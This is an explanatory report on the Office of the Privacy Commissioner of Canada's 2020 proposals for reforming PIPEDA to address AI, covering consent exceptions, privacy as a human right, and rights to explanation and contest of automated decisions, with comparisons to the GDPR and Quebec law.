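# The Canadian Privacy Commissioner's 2020 proposals for regulating AI through privacy law

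## What did Canada's Privacy Commissioner propose in 2020, and why?

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *A Regulatory Framework for AI* (2020) is a set of recommendations to the Canadian Parliament on how privacy law should deal with artificial intelligence. Daniel Therrien, then the Privacy Commissioner, published it on 12 November 2020 alongside a longer study that his office had commissioned from Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill University, titled *Policy Proposals for PIPEDA Reform to Address Artificial Intelligence Report* (2020). Both concern the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which governs how Canadian businesses handle personal information.

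The framework has four main recommendations:

- Companies should be able to use personal information for new purposes, including the training of AI, without always asking the person first.
- They should have this freedom only under a law that treats privacy as a human right.
- People should have a right to a meaningful explanation of automated decisions about them, such as a refused loan or a higher insurance premium, and a right to contest those decisions.
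- Companies should have to prove their compliance to the regulator on request, and the regulator should have the power to issue binding orders and fines.

The Commissioner offered the new freedom only in exchange for the new duties. Both seemed necessary because of what PIPEDA required of companies and how little the Commissioner could do when they ignored it.

### The law as it stood

Parliament enacted PIPEDA in 2000. It applies to private organizations that collect, use or disclose personal information in the course of commercial activity. The Privacy Act covers the federal government, and Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia have their own private-sector privacy laws.

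The central principle of PIPEDA is consent, which means a company generally needs a person's agreement before it collects, uses or discloses information about them. Under two other principles, the company must state its purpose when it collects the information and keep to that purpose, and it must collect no more than the purpose requires, which privacy lawyers call data minimization. For instance, an online shoe shop may ask for an address to deliver shoes, but not for a date of birth if the delivery doesn't require one. The shop would need the customer's consent again before using the address for an unrelated purpose.

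Enforcement was weak. As an ombudsperson, the Commissioner could investigate a company and recommend changes but could not issue orders or fines. Anyone who wanted a binding remedy had to go to court, which could take several years. Cofone pointed to Facebook as a company that had recently refused to comply with Canadian law.

### Why AI strains it

In January 2020, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada made the case against the existing rules in its *Consultation on the OPC’s Proposals for ensuring appropriate regulation of artificial intelligence* (2020), arguing that AI challenges every one of PIPEDA's foundational principles.

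The duty to state a purpose is hard to meet when a company runs machine learning over its records, because it is often looking for patterns that nobody has thought of yet. The consultation paper quoted the Information Accountability Foundation, a policy research group, as saying that "the insights data hold are not revealed until the data are analyzed". If so, the company cannot accurately describe its purpose when it asks for consent. Nobody can then apply the limit on collection either, because it depends on how much information the purpose requires.

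The size of the datasets is a separate problem, and the evidence for it is more mixed. The Information Technology Association of Canada, an industry group, told a parliamentary committee that access to vast amounts of data was the key to Canadian AI. The Commissioner also gave the other side. The United Kingdom's privacy regulator held that a company cannot justify collecting data merely because it later turns out to be useful for predictions, and that developers can often discard features that do not matter to the task. Cofone agreed that data minimization and stated purposes are realistic for AI, provided the law adds some flexibility. This is why the final proposals loosen the two principles for certain uses rather than abolish them.

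Another concern is inferences, or conclusions about a person that the person never supplied, such as a credit score. Someone who agrees to share a purchase history has not obviously agreed to whatever a model can infer from it, and may never learn that the company has inferred it. In the framework, the Commissioner warned that companies can still base decisions on such inferences. Companies can also discriminate unintentionally because, as Cofone noted, seemingly harmless data such as height or postal code can act as a statistical proxy for gender or race.

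All this makes a regulator that depends on complaints less useful, because people rarely complain about a practice they do not know exists.

### From eleven proposals to a final paper

The Commissioner opened the consultation on 28 January 2020 with eleven proposals, each followed by questions for experts, and asked for replies by 13 March. The office received 86 submissions and held meetings in Montreal and Toronto. Participants came from industry, academia, civil society and the legal community, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner issues proposals on regulating artificial intelligence* (2020), the news release that accompanied the final paper.

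The three documents differ in standing. The January paper contains the office's provisional ideas. The November framework contains its settled advice, though it is still only advice, since only Parliament can amend PIPEDA. The Cofone report carries a disclaimer that its opinions are the author's and do not necessarily reflect those of the office, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the Commissioner's policy. Several of Cofone's sixteen recommendations have no counterpart in the framework: a right for individuals to sue companies for breaches, lighter duties for small businesses, and a specific ceiling for fines. The framework also includes an exception to consent for "legitimate commercial interests", where Cofone had recommended a narrower one for the public good.

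A day after publication, McGill University's *Ignacio Cofone authors policy report for the Office of the Privacy Commissioner* (2020) noted that the government planned to present its own amendments to PIPEDA on 16 November. The Commissioner's advice therefore almost certainly came too late to shape the government's first draft of its bill.

The table compares each January proposal with the final framework.

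| Proposal, January 2020 | Outcome in the framework, November 2020 |
|---|---|
| 1. Define AI in the law | No definition of AI; special rules apply to "automated decision-making" |
| 2. Base the law on privacy as a human right | Retained; the definition of personal information would also expressly include inferences |
| 3. Right to object to automated decisions, and not to be subject to solely automated ones | A right to contest a decision before a human, alongside the existing ability to withdraw consent |
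| 4. Right to an explanation and greater transparency, possibly with public filings for algorithms | Right to a meaningful explanation retained; no public filings |
| 5. Privacy and human rights by design | Retained |
| 6. Make stated purposes and data minimization workable for AI | Both principles remain, with relief for internal research and statistics on de-identified information; compatible new purposes need no fresh consent |
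| 7. Alternatives to consent where consent is impracticable | Three new exceptions to consent, each subject to a privacy impact assessment and a balancing test |
| 8. Flexibility for de-identified information | Retained, with a ban on re-identification and financial penalties for it |
| 9. Traceability of data, processes and decisions across an AI system's life | A narrower duty to log and trace the collection and use of personal information |
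| 10. Demonstrable accountability, with mandatory third-party audits | Record-keeping and proactive inspections by the Commissioner; no mandatory audits |
| 11. Binding orders and financial penalties | Retained |

The Commissioner kept most of the January plan but dropped the definition of AI, partly because a majority of respondents opposed it. The rules apply instead to automated decision-making, which in the framework includes decisions in which a human also takes part.

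That choice means the most visible retreat, from a right to object to a right to contest, was only partial. Cofone reported complaints that a right to object would not always be technically possible without large compliance costs, and recommended a lighter duty to have a human take a second look at the decision. This remedy is weaker than a right to keep machines from deciding alone, but it covers more decisions, because a company could not avoid it by adding an employee to approve the software's recommendations.

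The other two dropped proposals concern outside scrutiny. One was public filings for algorithms, modelled on the disclosures that companies make to the American securities regulator. In January the Commissioner had said only that the office would "possibly support" them. The other was mandatory audits, which the Commissioner had firmly proposed. The framework gives no reason for leaving out either. Cofone writes that filings would burden companies and were not needed to protect individuals. Cofone's reasons for leaving out audits are that they would be expensive, that respondents opposed them, and that auditors might end up "rubber-stamping" whatever they found.

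Cofone argued, however, that voluntary audits would be enough in place of compulsory ones if the Commissioner could inspect companies proactively and individuals could also sue them, because the office's resources alone would not secure compliance. The framework adopted the inspections but not the right to sue, so it relies more heavily on the regulator than the advice behind it did.

### How much support was there?

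Cofone reports that 74% of responses to the consultation supported binding orders and financial penalties, and that 67% of respondents supported traceability. These are percentages of the people and organizations that chose to write in, not of the Canadian public. If all 86 submissions addressed the question, 74% is about 64 submissions.

A different mix of respondents could also have produced different majorities. A majority favoured looser rules for de-identified information, for example, but the private sector strongly supported them while some in civil society, the non-profit sector and academia were opposed. The percentages are decent evidence of support for stronger enforcement among people who follow privacy law closely, but of little else.

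### Did Europe require the reform?

Cofone argued that reform was "necessary to maintain adequacy status" and so to continue trading with the European Union. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, the European Commission may find that a country outside the EU protects personal data adequately, which allows companies to send data there from Europe without additional requirements. Canada has had such a finding since 2001, for recipients subject to PIPEDA.

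That claim always overstated the effect on trade. Companies can also transfer data under contractual safeguards, so losing adequacy would have made trade costlier without ending it. The predicted loss of adequacy has not happened so far either. On 15 January 2024 the European Commission concluded its review of eleven older adequacy findings and kept all of them, including Canada's, although Parliament had not reformed PIPEDA. The managing director for Canada at the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, was surprised that the law had passed the review "in its current state" (IAPP, 2024). The director had regarded protecting adequacy as one of the main reasons for the reform bill then before Parliament, and wrote that this reason "has disappeared".

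A later review by the European Commission could still be harder on PIPEDA. The *EDPB letter to the European Commission* (2024), sent that December by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, did not question the outcome of the Commission's review. It did list subjects that future reviews should describe in more detail, including safeguards around automated decisions, such as the right to learn the reasons for a decision and to contest it. The Commission's report on Canada had not mentioned these safeguards. The board considered them particularly important given the growth of AI, and they are close to the two rights that Therrien had asked Parliament to create. Rijo (2026) reported in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* that PIPEDA was still in force in September 2026 while a replacement, Bill C-36, waited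 in Parliament.

Canada also has more to lose than it did in 2020. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would let certain foreign cloud providers compete for sensitive public-sector work, but only if their home country holds an adequacy finding. In *What If the U.S. Demanded This?*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) reported that a leaked draft statement indicated Canada would seek that status. The digital trade agreement that Canada and the EU concluded on 30 October 2026 is unlikely to offer a way around the requirement. In *Canada's First Digital Trade Agreement*, Geist (2026) pointed out that the EU's negotiating directives ruled out negotiating its data protection rules.

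## What does the rights-based approach permit, and what does it demand in return?

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada wanted to relax the consent rule because it no longer protects people very well. Few people can understand the terms they accept, and companies can use that acceptance to justify unreasonable practices. Requiring consent can also block uses of data that would benefit the public. The Office therefore proposed to let companies use personal data in more ways without consent, and to add legal duties and outside supervision to make up for the control individuals would lose.

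Business groups had argued that the law should rely less on consent and more on companies being accountable for how they handle data. The Commissioner agreed that consent was inadequate but also wanted proof of compliance, because companies with more freedom would sometimes use it "in dubious ways".

### The three exceptions to consent

Consent would remain the rule, with three new exceptions:

- Internal research and statistics, including the training of AI. A company would first have to de-identify the information, which means removing the details that identify people. It could then use the information without consent, without having stated the purpose in advance, and without the usual data minimization limit.
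- Compatible purposes. A company could reuse information for a new purpose that has a "direct and relevant" connection to the original one. The Commissioner took this wording from Bill 64, Quebec's reform of its own privacy law, because vaguer wording in other laws had invited abuse.
- Legitimate commercial interests. This is a general exception for reasonable uses that nobody foresaw, and it resembles a provision in the GDPR. The company would have to de-identify the information as far as possible.

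The Commissioner included the third, open-ended exception because Parliament cannot predict every future use of data. Without it, companies would probably interpret implied consent so broadly that it became meaningless.

Before using any of the exceptions, a company would have to carry out a privacy impact assessment, a documented study of the risks to privacy and how to reduce them. If it could not reduce the risks enough, it would have to abandon the plan. It would also have to apply a three-part balancing test: what the purpose is, whether the use of the data is necessary and proportionate, and whether the interests and fundamental rights of the people concerned override that purpose.

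The ban on re-identification would cover any information that a company had de-identified under an exception. Apart from the new flexibility, the law would still apply to de-identified information.

### An example: a supermarket's purchase records

Suppose a supermarket chain has years of loyalty-card purchase records, which it collected to award points. It now wants to use them to train a model that predicts how much milk each shop will sell next week. Under PIPEDA, it would generally need its customers' consent for this new purpose.

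Under the research exception, the chain could remove the names, card numbers and addresses and train the model without asking anyone. If its privacy impact assessment found that a customer with unusual tastes in a small town was still recognizable, the chain could leave out rare products. The purpose is harmless, so the difficult part of the balancing test is necessity. If weekly sales totals predict demand just as well, the chain does not need individual customers' records.

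The research exception lifts the data minimization limit, but the balancing test still requires the use to be necessary, and the Commissioner did not explain how the two fit together. The most sensible reading is that the chain could use more data than it needs to award points, but no more than it needs for the model.

If the chain wanted to predict which customers are pregnant and send them offers, it would have to attach the predictions to named people. The research exception would then no longer apply, and matching the de-identified records back to names would break the ban. The chain could instead claim a compatible purpose or a legitimate commercial interest. But pregnancy is sensitive, and few people expect a supermarket to work it out, so the chain would probably fail the balancing test and need consent.

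Selling the de-identified records to a software company would also fall outside the research exception, which covers only internal use. Cofone would have allowed external sharing too, under agreements that prevent re-identification.

### Are the exceptions too loose?

Many civil society groups' concerns were about re-identification. In their response to the January consultation, Kak and Richardson (2020), of the AI Now Institute at New York University, cited a 2019 study finding that even heavily sampled anonymized datasets were unlikely to meet the GDPR's standard for anonymization. The Commissioner accepted that de-identification never removes all risk, which is the reason for the ban. However, a ban mainly restrains companies that the regulator can identify and fine, and does little to stop a thief from re-identifying people in a stolen dataset. Cofone would also have required technical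 safeguards against re-identification by outsiders.

Data can also harm people who have not been re-identified. Cofone, Qarri and Wiener (2021), in *Updating Canada’s Privacy Act for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that de-identified data still reveals trends about groups, which organizations can use to make decisions about people. If the supermarket chain learns from its model that shoppers in one neighbourhood have nowhere else to go, it can raise prices there without knowing anyone's name. Kak and Richardson expected privacy law to reach "hard limits" with this kind of harm because it is built around individuals. They wanted affected communities to take part in impact assessments and be able to reject a system. Under the Commissioner's proposal, the company would judge for itself whether the risks were acceptable and would not have to consult anyone.

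The exception for legitimate commercial interests is the easiest to abuse. When Bill C-11 proposed an exception for "socially beneficial" purposes, the computer scientist Mohamed Abdalla objected that "anything can be framed as such", according to National Magazine's *Should we recognize privacy as a human right?* His objection applies more strongly to the commercial exception, which doesn't require a company to claim any social benefit.

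The Commissioner had been stricter a year earlier. *Privacy Law Reform* (2019), the annual report to Parliament by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, describes conditions the office had once proposed for exceptions to consent. A company would have had to show that obtaining consent was impracticable, notify the office in advance, publish a notice and let individuals object. The 2020 framework includes none of these safeguards. The 2019 report also criticizes a government idea to exempt "standard business practices" from consent as a possible "gaping hole". The balancing test is the main safeguard against the exception for legitimate commercial interests becoming another such hole, so a lot depends on whether anyone checks how companies apply it.

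Cofone preferred the narrower exception, under which the law would have defined the public good as activity that is "beneficial to society and not simply of individual or commercial interest or profit". One example was a company working with government on a COVID-19 contact-tracing app. The company would have had to de-identify the data. The balancing test would have followed the one Canadian courts use for limits on constitutional rights, so the company would also have had to interfere with privacy as little as possible.

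If the supermarket wanted to predict which named customers were about to switch to a competitor, it could not use the public good exception under Cofone's version, because only the chain would benefit. Under the Commissioner's version, it could at least argue that it had a legitimate commercial interest. Cofone's rule would be easier to enforce, but companies would have to look for implied consent whenever a harmless commercial use did not fit another exception.

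Businesses had the opposite worry. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Canada* (2022), a commentary on the framework, welcomed the exceptions but found their limits unclear, and objected that the rules were not based on risk. The objection about risk is only partly fair, because the impact assessment and the balancing test both depend on the risk of the particular use, though a company would have to complete them even for a trivial use. Cofone would have exempted small businesses from the assessments if they had annual revenue below $25 million, handled the data of fewer than 50,000 people or devices a year, and earned less than half their revenue from personal information.

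### What changes when privacy is a human right

PIPEDA's purpose clause already mentions a right of privacy, but it also recognizes organizations' need to collect, use and disclose personal information. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Data Protection in Canada*, the law professor Teresa Scassa argues that recognizing this need undercuts the right.

The Commissioner's remedy was a new preamble and purpose clause, for which the 2019 annual report supplied model wording. The preamble would call privacy "a basic human right of every individual" and connect it to dignity, democracy and other rights. Cofone recommended both because a preamble can explain a law's aims but, unlike a purpose clause, is not binding. The digital rights group OpenMedia later argued similarly that recognition in Bill C-27's preamble alone would not be meaningful.

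These changes matter because courts use such clauses to interpret the rest of a law. PIPEDA allows companies to use information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, and a judge would read "appropriate" in light of the new wording. The wording would matter even more for a provision on legitimate commercial interests. Scassa notes that a European company relying on the equivalent provision must weigh its interest against the human rights of the people affected. She recommends that Canada adopt such a provision only within a law that gives priority to those rights.

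PIPEDA's main principles would also become enforceable duties. They are currently in a schedule that mixes obligations with recommendations, and the 2019 report compared the result to an industry code of conduct. Cofone proposed to repeal the schedule and turn its principles into rights. For example, "limiting collection" would become a right to data minimization. Companies might welcome some of this because the law's requirements would be clearer.

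Finally, the definition of personal information would expressly include inferences. This is mostly a clarification, because the Commissioner already treated credit scores as personal information, but it would remove doubt about whether newer kinds of prediction count. If the supermarket recorded that a customer was probably pregnant, the customer could ask to see that record and have it corrected if it was wrong.

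### Should privacy outweigh commerce?

In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's (2021) submission on Bill C-11, Commissioner Therrien wrote that companies can usually pursue their commercial aims and protect privacy at the same time, but that "when there is a conflict, I believe rights should prevail". His example was Clearview AI, which collected photographs of people from the internet to build a facial recognition tool for police. Therrien acknowledged that Canadian courts had read PIPEDA differently, as requiring them to reconcile privacy with commercial interests. He considered that a reasonable reading of the existing law, so he asked Parliament to change it.

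A working group of technology lawyers opposed the change in the Canadian Technology Law Association's *Can-Tech Submission to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner* (2020). They argued that PIPEDA's reasonableness requirement already recognizes privacy as a right, that human rights codes already apply to AI, and that any reform must keep the balance between privacy and the legitimate needs of business. They also cited an estimate by the accounting firm Ernst & Young that multinationals spent $7.8 billion to comply with Europe's GDPR. Because that figure covers the whole regulation, including its procedures and paperwork, it is a reason to be careful about new administrative duties but very little evidence of what calling privacy a human right would cost. IT World Canada reported that Therrien later accused some industry representatives of exaggerating the harm that stronger regulation would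 do.

In most cases the two sides would reach the same result. Scassa accepts that a rights-based law would still involve balancing, and the Commissioner's exceptions depend on it. They would disagree about a very profitable use of personal data that seriously damages privacy. If privacy and commerce are simply competing interests, a large enough commercial benefit can justify the damage, but if privacy is a right that prevails in a conflict, the company needs something more than profit to justify the intrusion.

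### Does Parliament have the power?

Parliament passed PIPEDA under its constitutional power to regulate trade and commerce, while the provinces are responsible for "property and civil rights". Some critics therefore worried that if Parliament rewrote PIPEDA as a human rights law, a court might strike it down for intruding on provincial jurisdiction. National Magazine reported this as one theory for why the government was reluctant to recognize privacy as a human right.

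The Commissioner commissioned a legal opinion on the question. In *The Constitutional Validity of Bill C-11, the Digital Charter Implementation Act*, Addario and Secter (2022) accepted that a federal law that protected privacy for its own sake would not fall under the general trade and commerce power, but argued that a law that protected privacy to sustain the economy would. They gave two reasons why a human rights preamble would not change this. First, consumers are less willing to take part in modern commerce if the law does not protect their information, so protecting privacy promotes trade. Second, both levels of government can regulate privacy, so a federal law would not take anything away from the provinces.

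Therrien went further and argued that a preamble would make the law safer. According to parliamentary proceedings published on openparliament.ca, he told a committee that the new clauses would "firmly ground the federal legislation in trade and commerce". The office had already revised its model preamble with this in mind. The 2019 version described privacy as essential to the trust on which Canada's "social fabric" depends. The 2021 version said the economy depends on this trust too, and added a clause stating that the law's objective was to promote electronic commerce by assuring people that their privacy rights would be respected.

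This is a good legal answer, though somewhat awkward for the Commissioner, who had to defend a fundamental right partly by arguing that it is good for business. It is also untested, since no court had ruled on whether even PIPEDA was constitutional, and Addario and Secter were writing for a client that wanted the amendments. Therrien's successor, Philippe Dufresne, still made recognition of privacy as a fundamental right the first of fifteen recommendations in his office's submission on Bill C-27.

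### Proving compliance

PIPEDA already makes companies accountable for the information they hold. But investigations of Facebook and the credit bureau Equifax had convinced the Commissioner that a company could claim to be accountable when it was not. Under demonstrable accountability, a company would have to show the regulator evidence that it was accountable.

Before collecting any data, a company would have to design its systems for privacy and human rights, using "appropriate technical and organizational measures". Cofone suggested that a design should fail this requirement if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative made the product unreasonably dangerous. Cofone also wanted the law to ban deceptive design, such as screens that steer people into sharing more than they intend.

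The company would then have to keep records of how it handles personal information, including what it collects and how it uses it. The supermarket, for example, should be able to show an inspector which purchase records went into its model. These records would also benefit individuals, because a company cannot properly explain an automated decision without knowing what data went into it.

The Commissioner could inspect these records without waiting for a complaint, as the office could already do with federal departments. The case for this is strong because the office accepted only 380 complaints under PIPEDA in 2018–19, very few for a law that covers much of Canadian business. Inspections are also the only real check on the new exceptions, since a company that uses data without consent does not have to tell the people concerned.

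The Mondaq commentary questioned whether the Privacy Commissioner was the right body to oversee AI so broadly, and criticized the framework for not providing for codes of practice written with industry. The Commissioner had said in the 2019 report that codes could be useful, but that a public authority independent of industry should develop and approve any legally binding ones so that companies would not be writing their own rules.

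If an inspection or investigation found a violation, the Commissioner could issue binding orders and fines. The framework gives no figures for fines, only the principle that they should be proportional to what a company might gain by ignoring privacy, since companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business. Cofone proposed a maximum of $10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with no minimum and with review by the Federal Court of Appeal. The percentage would set the maximum once turnover passed $500 million, so a company with $50 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to $1 billion.

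Cofone also wanted individuals to be able to sue without waiting for the Commissioner to investigate, with damages of $100 to $10,000 for each breach. To limit the cost to business, the law could give companies thirty days to fix a problem first and make people who bring frivolous claims pay the company's legal fees. Cofone conceded that the damages would often be too low to make an individual lawsuit worthwhile. They would matter most in class actions. If a company breached the rights of 100,000 customers, even the minimum would come to $10 million. The Commissioner had also called for a right to sue in the 2019 report, but left it out of the framework a year later.

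## How would the rights to explanation and to contest a decision work?

Suppose a man applies to a lender for a loan. The lender's model compares his application with the records of earlier borrowers and gives it a low score, and an employee signs the refusal. Under the Commissioner's proposals, he could ask the lender to explain the refusal and then to have a person reconsider it. In Europe and Quebec, his rights depend on how much the employee contributed to the decision.

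### Which decisions count as automated?

Both rights would apply to automated decision-making, not to AI as such. Cofone wanted the reform, PIPEDA's first major one in twenty years, to last for decades, and a definition of AI would become outdated. In *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020), written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Snyder Caron and Gupta pointed out that people stop calling a technology AI once they are used to it, as with predictive typing on phones. Defining the scope by type of software is no easier. Kak and Richardson described a New York City task force that spent 18 months on the subject without agreeing which applications to exempt. Its report suggested exempting spreadsheets, although people have used spreadsheets to automate decisions with harmful results.

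Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and Quebec's Bill 64 used the word "exclusively". Read literally, both leave out a loan applicant whose refusal was signed by an employee. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada wanted to drop such words so that the rights would also cover decisions in which a human takes part.

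Snyder Caron and Gupta warned about the "token human", but also about analysts who start out conscientious and gradually defer to the software. Kak and Richardson cited research by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, who found that people using algorithmic predictions to make decisions often could not judge whether a prediction was accurate or fair. These people also did not rely more on accurate predictions than on inaccurate ones.

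Cofone suggested wording for a guideline the Commissioner could issue. A decision would count as automated if machine learning proposed the result or narrowed the possible results, even if a person also took part. The loan refusal would clearly qualify. So would a hiring process in which software picks ten out of 500 résumés and a manager chooses among the ten. The 490 applicants the manager never considered could ask why the software excluded them.

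This wording mentions only machine learning, so the guideline might not cover a lender that used a traditional formula, such as one that adds points for income and subtracts points for debt. Cofone's proposed definition in the law itself would cover any decision that involves automated means.

The scope is also too wide in one respect, because the framework omits the GDPR's condition that a decision must have a significant effect. A shopper could in principle demand an explanation for not receiving a 5% coupon, so Parliament would probably have needed to add a threshold to exclude trivial decisions. Cofone did limit costs in other ways, by leaving out profiling that leads to no decision and decisions that people make without automated help. Covering those human decisions would also have extended a federal privacy law into areas such as employment law.

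### Asking for an explanation

The lender would have to tell people that it uses automated decision-making and that they have these rights, perhaps in a notice separate from its other legal terms, because applicants cannot ask about a model they don't know exists. It would have to provide the explanation only on request.

Cofone adapted a definition of "meaningful explanation" from French law, and the Commissioner recommended it as a model. Under this definition, an explanation could either help the person understand "the nature and elements of the decision" or set out "the rules that define the processing" and the decision's main characteristics. In the loan case, the lender might explain the decision by telling the applicant that his debts equal half his income and that he missed two payments last year. To explain the rules instead, it might tell him that the model uses income, debts and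 payment history, and that the lender refuses anyone who scores below 600.

Cofone's definition includes explanations of the decision and of the technology because scholars disagreed about which an explanation should address. But the definition joins them with "or", so a lender could send everyone it turned down the same description of its rules, and an applicant still would not know why he was rejected. Cofone wrote elsewhere in the report that an explanation should contain enough detail for the person to contest the decision. That condition belongs in the definition because a form letter is much cheaper than an individual explanation.

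There are also two ways to produce an explanation. A model-based explanation describes the model's parts, such as how much weight it gives to each factor. A decision-based explanation describes how changes to the inputs would affect the result, without examining the model's parts. The lender changes details of the application to see how the score changes, and might find that the applicant would have passed with $4,000 less debt. This kind of explanation is usually more useful to the applicant and reveals less about the model.

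Kak and Richardson wanted explanations to cover more: the kinds of decision the company automates, the factors and types of data involved, a readable description of the method, how staff use the result, and the likely consequences. Explaining how staff use the result is particularly important here, because the applicant would learn whether the employee had looked at anything besides the score. They also wanted the law to set a deadline for the answer, which the framework does not propose.

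Sometimes the explanation will reveal a plain mistake. If one of the missed payments belongs to another man with the same name, the applicant can have the record corrected.

### Contesting the refusal

The applicant could then put his case to a person at the lender. He might argue that the missed payment is not his, or that the model lowered his score for living in a postal code with many recent immigrants. In Cofone's version, the reviewer would look for systemic problems in how the algorithm makes decisions as well as errors in the file. The applicant could contest the decision whether the lender had relied on his consent or on one of the new exceptions.

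PIPEDA already lets people withdraw their consent, but that would not help the loan applicant, because the lender would have to stop using his information and so could not consider him for a loan. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada called this an "all-or-nothing decision", whereas a person who contests a decision can stay in the process.

The broader right to object in the January 2020 proposals has a similar weakness. Kak and Richardson doubted that people could use it without being harmed when the other side has far more power, because people who object might lose the service.

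The framework does not promise the applicant a different answer, or even a reviewer with the power to give one. Snyder Caron and Gupta tried to fix this with a "right to negotiate with a human". The lender's representative would have to:

- confirm that the decision did not rest on illegal discrimination or a breach of privacy or other rights;
- identify the factors that determined the result, and consider whether they were reasonable;
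- tell the applicant, where possible, what further information or action could change the result.

The representative would also need the authority to change the decision and enough training to understand the system's findings. Snyder Caron and Gupta still thought a bank should be free to use a person's behaviour on social networks to predict credit risk, even if some of its inferences seemed unreasonable, so long as it did not break the law. Their requirement of real authority would have improved the framework with little added burden, because a reviewer without it could only repeat the refusal.

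### The same refusal in Europe

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions and about the decisions' significance and expected consequences. Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person reach a human, give their point of view and contest the decision.

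The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since made the word "solely" less of an obstacle in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that she could end up with no explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not owe her one for a decision it had not made, and the lender did not have the information to give her one.

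In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, the lawyers Boardman and Lölfing summarize the judgment as holding that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that lenders rely on heavily in granting, refusing or ending contracts. A commentary on the judgment, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, notes that a bank employee had made the final refusal, much as in the loan example.

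The applicant would therefore have a good but not certain case in Europe. His lender built its own model, so the German court's concern about a gap between two companies does not apply. But he would have to show that the employee relied heavily on the score, and only the lender knows how often its employees overrule the model. Under the Canadian framework, he would not have to prove anything about the employee.

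However, the framework does not address the problem that SCHUFA raised. A Canadian lender that bought its scores from a credit bureau would owe the explanation but might not know how the bureau had calculated them.

### Trade secrets

The Commissioner argued that a company should never refuse an explanation on the grounds of trade secrecy, since it can always explain something without revealing its intellectual property. Cofone agreed that trade secrets should not keep essential information from people, and cited the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Ewert v. Canada*. The court held that the federal prison service had not taken reasonable steps to check that its psychological risk tests were accurate for Indigenous prisoners. Because the case concerned accuracy and a public body, it only indirectly supports a duty on private lenders to disclose information.

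Better support has come from the EU Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, in which a customer could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court had already found that the company failed to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, and another court asked what the company had to do. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how.

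The company does not have to hand over the algorithm. If an explanation would reveal a trade secret, the dispute can go to closed proceedings, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains. Cofone had suggested a similar approach in 2020, using sealed filings and protective orders. The ruling doesn't bind Canada, but it makes it hard to argue that explanation rights would destroy trade secrets.

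### What Quebec's law adds

Quebec adopted Bill 64 in 2021 as Law 25, and its rules on automated decisions are now in force. A person can learn which personal information a company used and the reasons and factors behind the decision. They can also present observations to an employee who can review the decision. These rights are more specific than those the Commissioner proposed, but they still apply only to decisions based "exclusively" on automated processing. The table applies these rules to the loan applicant.

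| | The framework (proposed) | GDPR | Quebec's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the refusal covered? | Yes, because a model suggested the outcome | Probably, if the lender relied heavily on the score | Probably not, if the employee had a real part in the decision |
| What could he learn? | The elements of the decision, or the rules behind it | Which of his data the lender used and how, and the expected consequences | The personal information used, and the reasons and factors behind the decision |
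| How could he challenge it? | Put his case to a human, who takes a second look | Reach a human, give his view and contest the decision | Present observations to an employee who can review the decision |

### Can the lender give a true explanation?

Snyder Caron and Gupta thought that explaining the logic of complex AI systems was an "intractable problem", and they offered negotiation partly as a way around it. Cofone replied that a company can always explain something, even about the most inscrutable model. The company can present the input data, the training data, the model and, if intellectual property law does not protect it, the code.

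This reply is not very convincing. The applicant could not use the records of thousands of other borrowers to work out why the lender refused him, and showing him those records would violate the borrowers' privacy. A decision-based explanation is a much better answer because the lender can produce one without understanding how the model works internally.

Such explanations can still be wrong. Suppose the model refuses anyone who has either high debts or a recent change of address, and the applicant has both. If the lender tests the model by changing only one of these factors at a time, the model still refuses him each time. The test would suggest that neither factor mattered, when both did. A lender could also mislead people with a true statement, for instance by mentioning the applicant's debts and leaving out his postal code.

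He could not detect either problem. European law requires a description of the procedure "actually applied", which at least gives a court something to check an explanation against. The framework has no equivalent requirement, although the Commissioner could compare explanations with a lender's records during an inspection.

Some respondents worried that a right to an explanation would force companies to use simpler and less accurate models. Cofone answered that this would happen only under an extreme version of the right that prevented developers from using less explainable technology. This is correct, since the framework would let the lender keep its model. But the applicant may then get a vaguer explanation of a more accurate model's decision.

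People might also use explanations to game the system. Snyder Caron and Gupta mentioned job applicants in South Korea who take classes on how to beat AI interview software. With loans, much of this would be harmless, because an applicant who pays off debts to raise his score becomes a safer borrower. But a lender would have better reason to be vague about its fraud checks.

### Is human review more than a formality?

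The Commissioner's reasoning is a little awkward. The framework drops the word "solely" because a human involved in a decision may add nothing to it, but then relies on a human reviewer to correct the decision. The research that Kak and Richardson cited applies as much to that reviewer as to the employee who signed the refusal.

The applicant's own account and his specific reason to doubt the score give the reviewer one advantage. They should be enough to reveal that the missed payment was the other man's. The reviewer is much less likely to detect a biased model, because no one can tell from a single file whether the lender refuses immigrants more often than other people with the same finances.

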